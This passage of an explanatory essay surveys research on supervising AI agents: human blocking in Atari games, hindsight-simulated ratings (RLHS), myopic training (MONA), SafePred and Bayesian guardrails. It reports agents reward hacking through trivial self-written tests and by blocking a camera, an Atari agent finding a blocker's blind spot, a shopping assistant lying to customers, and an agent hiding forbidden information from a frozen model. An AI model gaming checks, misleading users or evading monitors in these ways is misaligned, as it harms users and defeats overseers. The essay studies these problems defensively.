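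*Road Runner* was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But an agent that earns reward from a forbidden outcome is in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, and after 16 million frames this one discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent still died once every 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

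The cost of this method rises as the agent gets safer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For *Pong* this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Recent work on robots therefore tries to automate the supervisor's role from the start. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a separate agent learns when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person can still take over if needed.

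Blocking also requires the supervisor to recognize dangerous actions, which giving advice does not. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it's complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize the danger when they see it. For example, the firm's administrator would never write a 300-line script that quietly overwrites the backups, but might well approve one that the disk agent had written.

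### Do similar situations have similar outcomes?

The guarantees for asking and abstaining depend on similar situations having similar outcomes. Plaut and colleagues consider the objection that the risk from a spot on an X-ray might jump once the spot is wider than 3 millimeters. A spot of 3.1 millimeters would then call for a different decision than a spot of 3 millimeters, though the two look almost the same. The researchers reply that the two spots would be dissimilar in a good description of the situation. The agent doesn't need this description, but it must accurately measure how much a new situation differs from earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built yet.

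The disk agent may find two folders with similar names, sizes and dates, only one of which has a backup. Suppose the distance between them is 0.01, and deleting the folder without a backup is certain to cause a catastrophe. L must then be at least 100, and the bound on the agent's risk grows in proportion to L. If the agent's information about the two folders is identical, the distance is zero and no value of L is large enough. The agent would have to look for a second copy before it decides, and a measure of similarity gives it no reason to do that.

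An agent that had already cleaned up many servers would have seen hundreds of folders like the one the accounting firm lost. It would have had no reason to ask for help or abstain, because everything about the situation was familiar.

### Is doing nothing safe?

In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining never does any harm. This assumption is often reasonable for a single deletion, since deleting a folder can usually wait until tomorrow. It is less reasonable if the disk is nearly full and the firm's accounting software will stop saving new entries when the disk runs out of space. A car on a motorway can't safely abstain from driving either.

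Stopping in the middle of a task can also be dangerous. If the disk agent is moving a database in parts and stops halfway, it may leave neither the old copy nor the new one working. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment. By contrast, they note, a player about to lose a point in *Pong* often can't save it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. Asking for help at that stage is useless, and in a fast-moving environment a person may not be able to answer in time.

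Developers can sometimes make stopping safe by changing the order of the steps. If the disk agent copies a folder, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, it can stop after any step without losing data. It can also wait safely for an answer from the administrator.

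## Should training reward real outcomes or forecasts of them?

The administrator approves a command from the disk agent based on a forecast of what the command will do. Developers can use approvals like this as training rewards, or wait and reward the agent for how things turned out. Two papers from 2025 seem to give opposite advice. Liang and colleagues found that raters' forecasts are unreliable because an AI system can make raters too hopeful, so they recommend showing raters an outcome before they rate. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding outcomes lets an agent learn high-scoring multi-step plans that nobody wanted, so they recommend rewarding forecasts.

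### Customers who expect too much

Liang and colleagues tested assistants for online shops. Only the assistant can see each product's features, so the customer has to ask about them. Each customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a product with the feature is worth the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so the best possible result is 1.

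Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the assistant claims that the cheapest one has 8K and the customer is 95% convinced, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, but it is actually worth −1. A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects the expected value, so it rewards the lie.

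Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two values:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (the television has 8K resolution, or it doesn't), and U(s) is how well the customer does in that state. In the foresight value, b(s) is the probability the customer gives to s after the conversation. In the hindsight value, P(s) is the probability from a world model that doesn't take the conversation as input. The assistant's words still affect the hindsight value through what the customer buys, but they can't raise the world model's probability that a television has a feature it lacks.

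Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), does this with a large language model that plays the customer. The model talks to the assistant, chooses what to buy and is shown a simulated outcome that reveals whether the product has the feature. It judges the assistant's service only after seeing this outcome. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such judgements for training. To check that the simulated customers were realistic, they had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. The majority preference matched the language model's in all 10, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

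A 7-billion-parameter assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to please its simulated customers but serve them badly. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average rating was 0.97, but the average value of their decisions was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the value to 0.18. The value was still 0.12 when the assistant's own model ran the simulations, though it was less accurate than the larger model.

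The researchers then had 200 people shop in 10 scenarios. Half talked to an assistant trained on immediate ratings, as in ordinary RLHF, and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
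|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. The ordinary assistant's immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well customers did. However, the participants weren't spending their own money, and a shopping requirement is much easier to check than most advice.

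The effects also carried over to other tasks, although the training used only shopping conversations. On a set of tests for made-up answers, a model's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only a $950 model had them, when a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, a purchase worth 770/950, or 0.81, by the formula above. The customer would still have had no complaint in hindsight, because the simulation revealed only whether the chosen dishwasher met the requirement. When Liang and colleagues instead revealed everything about all the products, ratings matched real value more closely.

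A simulation also has to run for long enough. If it covers N steps, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error could reach 3.1 after 10 steps, but only about 0.05 after 50. For the disk agent, a simulation that stops after two weeks would miss the client who asks for the records in the third week.

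### Good results from a bad plan

Now suppose developers reward the disk agent for freeing space if nobody reports a missing file within thirty days. The agent could delete a folder after removing it from the server's search index. Staff who search for the folder would find nothing and might assume it had never existed. Neither step would earn the reward alone, because deleting the folder would bring complaints and changing the index would free no space.

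Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, call it multi-step reward hacking when an agent earns a high total reward through a bad plan that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits earlier steps for the final reward. Developers could penalize such a plan once they noticed it, but an agent might learn plans that no overseer understands well enough to recognize as bad.

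Their method is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In each state s, training favors the action a that maximizes

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

and ignores all later rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. This is the myopic part. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. If the disk agent edits the search index, the administrator rates that edit by itself. The agent gets no extra reward for the edit when thirty days pass without a complaint.

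Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what such an agent has a reason to influence. Their diagram has arrows from each action to the state it affects, from each state to the next, and from states to rewards. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i affects all later states, and all later rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval at step i count, so the agent has a control incentive over those two and the current state, but not over later states or rewards.

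The theorem doesn't rule out an agent gaining by influencing the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that a harmful action is useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry out a multi-step hack, since a step that looks good by itself might happen to set one up.

#### Writing tests and then passing them

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each training method ten times.

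Suppose an agent writes either a thorough set of tests or a trivial one. The two sets are equally correct and each earn 0.1, but the agent's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 0.8 for the thorough set and 1.1 for the trivial set, while MONA credits it with 0.1 for either.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, so its code could pass by returning the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, which reduced a small penalty for long code by 0.016. Later in training, the agent's code often returned a fixed answer. The MONA agent used the sorting command in the sorting problem. It received less reward than the ordinary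 agent, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

MONA gave the agent no reason to write trivial tests, but no direct reason to write thorough ones. The agent probably kept writing varied tests because the original model already did. That model was also unusual, because the researchers had told it to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve.

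#### Blocking the camera

The other experiment used a grid of 16 squares, where an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. If the proper solution takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90. If blocking the camera first and pushing in both boxes takes 30 steps, that earns 1.70. The developers wanted only one box in the hole, and their own scale subtracted a point for the second, so the hack would score −0.30 on that scale.

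For the approval, Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best policy under the developers' own scale, then used its expected future reward in each state. An independent researcher, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data that the MONA team had released for neural-network agents:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
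| Pushed in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training. The agent unlearned this hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the training horizon, the number of steps ahead that training took into account. Longer horizons made the hack more common, but with poor approval the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. When they made the camera harder to block, the hack took more steps and appeared only at longer horizons. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

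### Where would good approval come from?

In the grid experiment, MONA's overseer already had the right plan. Heath replaced it with two small learned models. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with adjusted probabilities, the agent never hacked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

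This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails at everything may also fail to hack. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath's overseer also learned from labelled examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize the hack in advance.

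Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy. They also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward the expert would get by taking over after the agent's action.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have given it low approval. This drawback matters less for an agent that deletes files from a disk, where a brilliant deletion that the overseer can't understand is worth little. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because developers could still detect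 most reward hacking and fix it before it did great damage.

### Do the two results conflict?

RLHS and MONA each block a different way for an agent to influence its own grade. RLHS stops the assistant from getting a better grade by raising the customer's hopes, and MONA stops an early action from earning credit by changing later rewards.

The disk agent could use either kind of influence. If it reports that it has "removed obsolete data", it makes the rater too hopeful about a single deletion. MONA doesn't prevent this, since the report and the deletion can both belong to one step. Nor would it stop the agent in the test-writing task from copying the expected answers straight into its code. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe RLHS as a remedy for single-step hacking, and would prefer to combine foresight feedback with other ways of helping overseers judge each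 step.

If the agent edits the search index before deleting a folder, waiting for the real outcome makes things worse, because training then rewards the edit when the staff don't complain. Simulated staff might not complain either, so a rater who saw only their complaints would approve. But developers who build a simulated server know which files have no second copy, so they can tell the rater that one of them is gone, which real staff can't see.

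The experiments differ in whether the agent could tamper with the measurement of the outcome. The shopping assistant could mislead a customer about a television's resolution, but it couldn't change the resolution or stop the simulator from reporting it. The other agents wrote their own tests or blocked the camera meant to watch them. An outcome is a much better basis for a reward when the agent can't change how developers measure it.

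### Does a simulated outcome count as an outcome?

MONA requires that approval not depend on what the agent's action actually led to. Simulated outcomes seem to satisfy this, because nothing has happened in the real world when the rater grades the action. The agent has no incentive to control the real search index if its grade comes from a simulated one.

But the agent can still learn a plan that works in the simulator, and if the simulator is accurate, the plan will work on the real server too. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval, from safer to less safe. In one of the safer ways, an overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what follows. It is less safe for the overseer to finish the task in a simulator and use the result, and less safe still for the agent itself to finish the task there. If the simulator is perfect, letting the agent finish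 the task gives it much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. A cruder simulator at least removes the reward for exploiting anything the simulator leaves out.

RLHS is probably closest to the version in which the overseer finishes the task, because the simulated customer makes the purchase after the assistant speaks. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent could nudge such an overseer into unknowingly completing a hack.

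A similar problem arose in another two-step task, where the agent's approval for the first step depended on the outcome of the second. A frozen model, which did not learn during training, carried out the second step, and its score determined the approval. The agent learned to hide forbidden information in its first-step text. The frozen model's decisions then depended on that information, and the score rose. Ignoring later rewards didn't prevent this, because the approval itself depended on the later result.

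Simulated hindsight won't necessarily bring back multi-step hacking. The hack worked because the score rewarded decisions that the developers didn't want. In the shopping experiments, the score measured how well the product met the customer's needs, so the assistant could score well by steering the customer towards a suitable product. The assistant might still learn to exploit the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator always wrongly credited one brand with 8K resolution, the assistant could score well by selling that brand.

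The two papers therefore disagree about what better simulators will do. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, since raters will see more realistic consequences. Farquhar and colleagues think greater accuracy will make training on simulated outcomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning, including the hacks it teaches. They could both be right, because a better simulator reduces the harm from false hopes but also makes a plan for fooling the outcome measure more likely to work in reality.

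For the disk agent, a developer could combine parts of both methods. The agent's reward for each command would be that command's grade alone, and the rater would see a simulation of the whole server after the command, without the agent's report. The simulation would show the deletion of the only copy of some data, however the agent described it, and a later lack of complaints wouldn't add to the reward for editing the index. This approach would still fail if the simulator lacked information about which folders had backups, or if the rater didn't think to look.

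### Learning from what users do later

Two 2026 papers also criticize immediate ratings. *Position* (2026) argues that judgements from a single session favor agreement and smooth conversation even when a user would be better off with some discomfort. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single rating during the interaction can mislead when consequences take time to appear, and that methods should account for how users' judgements change.

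Developers can also use real behavior, as Cursor did with its coding model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) discusses an earlier method that trained a reward model to predict whether real users would react positively. That method improved results in live use but created pressure towards reward hacking. The paper's own method instead predicts several kinds of user behavior over several time periods. If the system starts to exploit one of these behaviors, developers can identify it and give it a negative weight.

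This makes a hack easier to diagnose than a single score does, but someone still has to recognize it.

### Predicted consequences for society

Sun and colleagues use forecasts as a training signal for advice whose harm might spread far beyond the user. Their simulator generates chains of events that could follow from an answer and estimates whether each event would happen within days, months or years. It stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if all the latest events are unlikely. The advising model then revises its answer.

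In one example, a car engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily changes how the engine runs. The original answer explained how to build it. After the simulator predicted investigations and a public outcry, the revised answer advised against the idea. Sun and colleagues based the example on the Volkswagen emissions scandal and removed the names and dates. A language model trained on accounts of the scandal might still have recognized it, so the example is weak evidence that the simulator can forecast something new.

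In the first test, which involved no retraining, a 13-billion-parameter model used the simulated consequences to revise its answers. GPT-4o compared the revised answers with those from a method in which several models debate, the strongest competitor on most of the tests. On three sets of safety prompts, the revised answers won 92%, 76% and 54% of the comparisons and lost 2%, 14% and 25%. The third set, where the advantage was smallest, included long fictional stories that concealed a harmful request. The method also improved the detection of indirect harm by more than 20% on 100 new prompts that looked harmless.

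Sun and colleagues trained the model on 12,000 prompts to prefer the revised answers. The retrained model won more comparisons than it lost, but ties were more common than before. Against a model trained on its own unaided revisions, it tied in 61% of comparisons on one set.

These results are another language model's judgments of how safe the answers were. Nobody tested the advice in the real world to see whether it led to better consequences or whether the simulator had predicted them correctly. Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the simulations, 71.6% were causal, such as an event that wouldn't follow from the one before it. Even accurate forecasts didn't always make the answers safe. In one case, the simulator correctly described who would suffer from a robbery, but the revised answer still advised the robber on how long the getaway driver should wait.

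Unlike the world model in RLHS, this simulator reads the answer it is evaluating. An answer that describes a plan in reassuring terms might therefore get a more favorable forecast. This risk is limited when developers collect the revised answers once and train on them, because the model can't keep adjusting its wording to get better forecasts. Repeated rounds of simulation and training would give it more opportunity to do so.

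The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), also discards the severity that the simulator estimated. For each pair of answers, it minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(revised)/π₀(revised)) − log(π(original)/π₀(original))])

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to an answer, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β controls how far training moves the model. At the start, π equals π₀, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If one revision prevents a minor inconvenience and another prevents a firm from losing all its records, the two pairs start with the same weight.

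## How well can an agent predict consequences before it acts?

Forecasts can prevent harm even if nobody uses them for training. An agent can check each action just before taking it, usually in four steps:

1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
2. A world model predicts the result of each action.
3. A checker judges the predicted results, for example against a list of safety policies.
4. The agent carries out an acceptable action, revises its proposal and tries again, or stops and asks a person.

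For the accounting firm, such a check would use some computing time and cause a short delay. It could still fail to save the records if the prediction is inaccurate, if the checker accepts a harmful result, or if the agent uses the warning poorly.

### A guardrail that looks ahead

SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues, is for agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. It uses a single language model as both the world model and the checker. For each proposed action, this model receives a text version of the screen, the action, the user's task, the safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan.

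The model first writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen, such as a dialog box opening. It then writes a long-term prediction of whether the action will help with the task, create an obstacle that may be permanent, or lead away from what the user wanted. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable when the screen can change or an attacker can intervene at any point.

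Next, the model lists the policies that the predicted results would violate, and a fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the model explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts. In the published examples, the threshold is 0.7 and every action scores either 0 or 0.8, so any threshold between those two scores would flag the same actions.

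In one example, an agent had written a script and was about to run it with administrator rights. The model predicted that the agent would type "password" at the password prompt, which would probably fail and might leave a guessed password in a log or script. After the warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 from the WASP benchmark. All the WASP tasks and some of the OS-Harm tasks involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In the other OS-Harm tasks, the danger comes from the agent's own behavior. Only 44 of the 184 tasks, all from OS-Harm, concern delayed harm, such as insecure code or a password stored in plain text.

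The table shows how many tasks the agent carried out without violating a policy, calculated from the percentages in the paper. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that checks the agent's output against policies without forecasting.

| Kind of risk | Tasks | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed harm (OS-Harm) | 44 | 41 | 41 | 44 |
| Immediate harm (OS-Harm) | 56 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
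| Immediate attacks (WASP) | 84 | 46 | 78 | 82 |

Agents avoided violations in 48 more tasks with SafePred than with no guardrail, but only three of those tasks involved delayed harm. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, the three violations returned. The prediction may well have prevented them, but three tasks are too few to establish how well it works. A general safety warning in the agent's instructions also prevented every violation in the 44 delayed-harm tasks.

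With the warning, however, the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail, 3 with HarmonyGuard and 11 with SafePred. (The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is its overall rate for OS-Harm. Subtracting the immediate-harm tasks leaves 11 of 44, or 25%.) On WASP, the agent completed 82 of 84 tasks with SafePred and 53 without a guardrail, largely because it stopped following the attackers' instructions.

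Tasks took about three times as long with SafePred as without a guardrail. HarmonyGuard was just as slow, so most of the delay seems to come from checking and revising actions, whether or not the check includes a forecast.

### Having a forecast and using it

SafePred makes the agent respond to its forecasts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let agents decide whether to look ahead. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling into a hole, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. On each turn, an agent could act or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The forecasts were accurate, so any failure to benefit from them came from how the agents used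 them.

Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and slightly raised the other two. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of runs, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every run, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Agents did even worse on average when the researchers told them to simulate every action before taking it than when simulation was optional.

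Agents often got stuck in loops, replanning after each simulation without making progress. Those that simulated more also failed more often, although this could be partly because they simulated more on hard tasks. The rules of the test may also have contributed, because each simulation used up one of a limited number of turns, according to Qian and colleagues.

A simulator can still help an agent that uses it well. With one, GPT-5's success rate on the grid with holes rose from 77% to 89%. GPT-5 was the most advanced model in the study, and later models may be better at using simulators. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several alternatives and compare them, because an agent that simulates only its favorite idea tends to use the result to confirm what it already believes.

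In *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents compare the predicted results of possible actions before choosing one. The researchers trained a world model on recorded use of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Given a screenshot and a proposed action, the model describes what will change and then generates the next screenshot. For example, an agent that had to protect an Excel workbook with a password compared the predicted results of several clicks and chose "Protect Workbook".

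The average gains were small. With predicted screenshots, GPT-4o's task score rose from 0.456 to 0.472, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 0.390 to 0.419. All four models that Guan and colleagues tested scored lower with both screenshots and written descriptions than with screenshots alone, and two scored lower than with no forecast. The researchers suspect that the agents couldn't resolve contradictions between the text and the image. The world model also predicts only the next screen, so it could show the disk agent that a folder will be gone, but not that a client will ask for it three weeks later.

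### Tools that declare what they do

For some actions, an agent doesn't need a simulation, because whoever wrote the tool already knows what it does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which each tool has a label recording whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible, since the recipients may already have read it.

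The researchers used these labels to check training examples in which an agent asks the user before doing anything irreversible. A model with 4 billion parameters took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks before training, and none after.

The habit did not carry over well to an online shop whose tools were new to the model. In 547 shopping tasks, unconfirmed irreversible actions rose from 7 before training to between 24 and 37 afterwards, depending on the training data. The trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchases. The models had seen the tools' names and descriptions but not the labels, so Kovalenko and Redchych think the models learned to ask before using particular tools. Adding the labels to the descriptions and renaming some tools during training reduced unconfirmed irreversible actions to 19, still more than before training.

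They also continued training one model with examples of mistakes to avoid. The most cautious method reduced unconfirmed irreversible actions to 5, compared with 24 for a model given the same amount of extra training on good examples only. But the model successfully completed 67% of shopping tasks instead of 84%. Similarly, a label on the disk agent's delete command could warn the agent that deletion is permanent, but it would give the same warning whether or not the folder had a backup.

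### Errors that grow and errors that planners find

A forecast of many steps can fail at any of them. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right and the forecast depends on all of them, the forecast has a 77% chance of being right after 5 steps and a 36% chance after 20. This assumes that errors are independent, but one mistake can make the next more likely because the world model predicts each step from the one before.

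In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well three language models predict the consequences of actions. When the models had to choose which of two screens would follow an action, they were right 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they had to plan a whole task from memory, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the correct procedure for the website or program. With a relevant tutorial, 85% to 95% matched.

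The same pattern appeared when agents used the forecasts to choose actions. Success rates stopped improving after about two simulated steps and then fell when the world model relied on memory. They peaked at about three steps with Mei and colleagues' version, which looks up tutorials first. On a set of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 38.5% of the time with this version and 31.2% with the older one. The two versions also differ in how they simulate steps and rank the results, so the tutorials may not account for the whole gain.

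In the case of the lost records, an agent could guess directly that an accounting firm may need a client's records again, without simulating the three weeks in between. SafePred's long-term prediction makes this kind of guess. This avoids building up errors from step to step, but the guess can still be wrong.

A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions whose results the world model overestimates. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as one reason why accurate prediction on average doesn't make an agent safe.

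Suppose a world model recognizes 90% of dangerous commands. If the disk agent considers 20 dangerous commands and the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one looks safe. An agent that retries after each rejection, proposing up to five dangerous commands, has a 41% chance of getting one past the check. Real proposals often resemble each other, so the errors won't be fully independent. But an agent that has trained against the check may find the check's mistakes much faster than chance, as the *Road Runner* agent did by finding where the Blocker failed to detect danger.

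To catch harms that no specific policy covers, Chen and colleagues add a general policy that every action must serve the user's task. In their examples, it caught an agent that kept clicking the same button and another whose repair would have broken a program. This policy would help the accounting firm less, because deleting a large folder does serve the task of freeing disk space. Measures of an action's overall impact are meant to avoid the need for a complete list of harms.

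### When most alarms are false

A checker can also block safe actions. When Chen and colleagues had SafePred label individual steps from recorded WASP tasks, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. At that rate, a task with 30 safe steps has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Smaller language models without special training were more likely to treat reasonable exploration as dangerous.

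When danger is rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 would destroy an only copy, and the checker detects 95% of these. Chen and colleagues don't report a detection rate, so the 95% is an assumption, but the false-alarm rate here is their 4.5%. For 100,000 proposed deletions, the results would be:

| | Dangerous deletions | Safe deletions |
|---|---|---|
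| Checker raises an alarm | 95 | 4,496 |
| Checker allows the deletion | 5 | 95,404 |

Only about one alarm in 48 is real. At one minute each, the administrator would need about 77 hours to review them all, and someone who had just dismissed 40 false alarms might easily dismiss a real one.

The checker can still be worth using. With the earlier rewards of 1 for a deletion and −100 for a loss, blocking the 95 dangerous deletions saves 9,405 points, while blocking the safe ones gives up at most 4,496. But if only one deletion in 100,000 is dangerous, the checker is worthwhile only when the penalty for a loss is more than about 4,700 points. A hospital might accept that many false alarms to protect its patient records, but a firm clearing out old installation files probably wouldn't.

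A false alarm also does less harm if the agent can find another way to do the task. SafePred gives the agent advice and another attempt, so many false alarms may only delay the task. They would do much more harm if the agent abandoned the task after every alarm.

### Can a guardrail guarantee a low risk?

Checkers like SafePred don't guarantee that their forecasts are right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to find a mathematical upper bound on the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Their guardrail uses many theories, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. It applies Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the theories that have best predicted past observations.

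Suppose two theories fit everything the disk agent has seen. The first, with 97% of the weight, is that a nightly backup covers every folder, so deletion is harmless. The second, with 3%, is that the backup skips old folders, so deletion has a 90% chance of destroying something important. The average risk is 0.03 × 0.9, or 2.7%. A guardrail that allows risks of up to 5% would therefore permit the deletion, even though the risk is 90% if the second theory is true.

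Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk under any plausible theory. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is 1%, both backup theories qualify, so the estimated risk is 90% and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If α is 5%, the guardrail excludes the less likely theory and allows the deletion.

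The main theorem assumes that

α < δ × initial weight of the true theory

where δ is the chance of failure that developers are willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every step:

true risk ≤ highest risk under any plausible theory

The proof works because evidence rarely counts strongly against a true theory. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. If the weight never falls that far, the true theory always stays among the plausible ones, so the highest risk among them is at least the true risk. This holds even when the agent's actions affect what it observes.

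The bound requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. If its initial weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be less than one in a hundred million. A theory with a tiny share of the weight could then block an action, much as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. The theorem doesn't limit how many harmless actions the guardrail will reject. If the observations are independent samples from a fixed source, a simpler rule finds the theory with the highest product of weight and risk, and uses that theory's risk as its estimate. With enough data, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

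In a test of these guardrails, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and an explosion ended the run if a reward was too high. The agent began with equal weight on 1,024 theories about the rewards. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With middling values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives no guarantee in this test once α exceeds 1/1,024.

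Even a guardrail that used the true theory could not prevent frequent explosions when it allowed a 10% risk on each action. If all 25 actions in a run carried that risk, the chance of an explosion would be 93%.

The theorem also assumes that the guardrail can calculate each theory's weight exactly, which is impossible for anything as complicated as a firm's computer system. A neural network could approximate the weights, but Bengio and colleagues have not proved that the bound still holds when the network makes errors. They list as an open problem how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimate. Someone also has to define harm for the guardrail or provide data from which it can learn the definition.

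The guardrail offers some protection against an agent that hides harm from its overseers. As long as the records are accurate, "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both interpretations, so if the correct one counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

### Could the predictor itself be dangerous?

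A language model that predicts harm might have picked up its own goals in training and might then understate the risk of actions that serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility with a design called Scientist AI. It separates a predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true, from the software that plans and proposes actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the planning software proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and other safeguards check the system independently.

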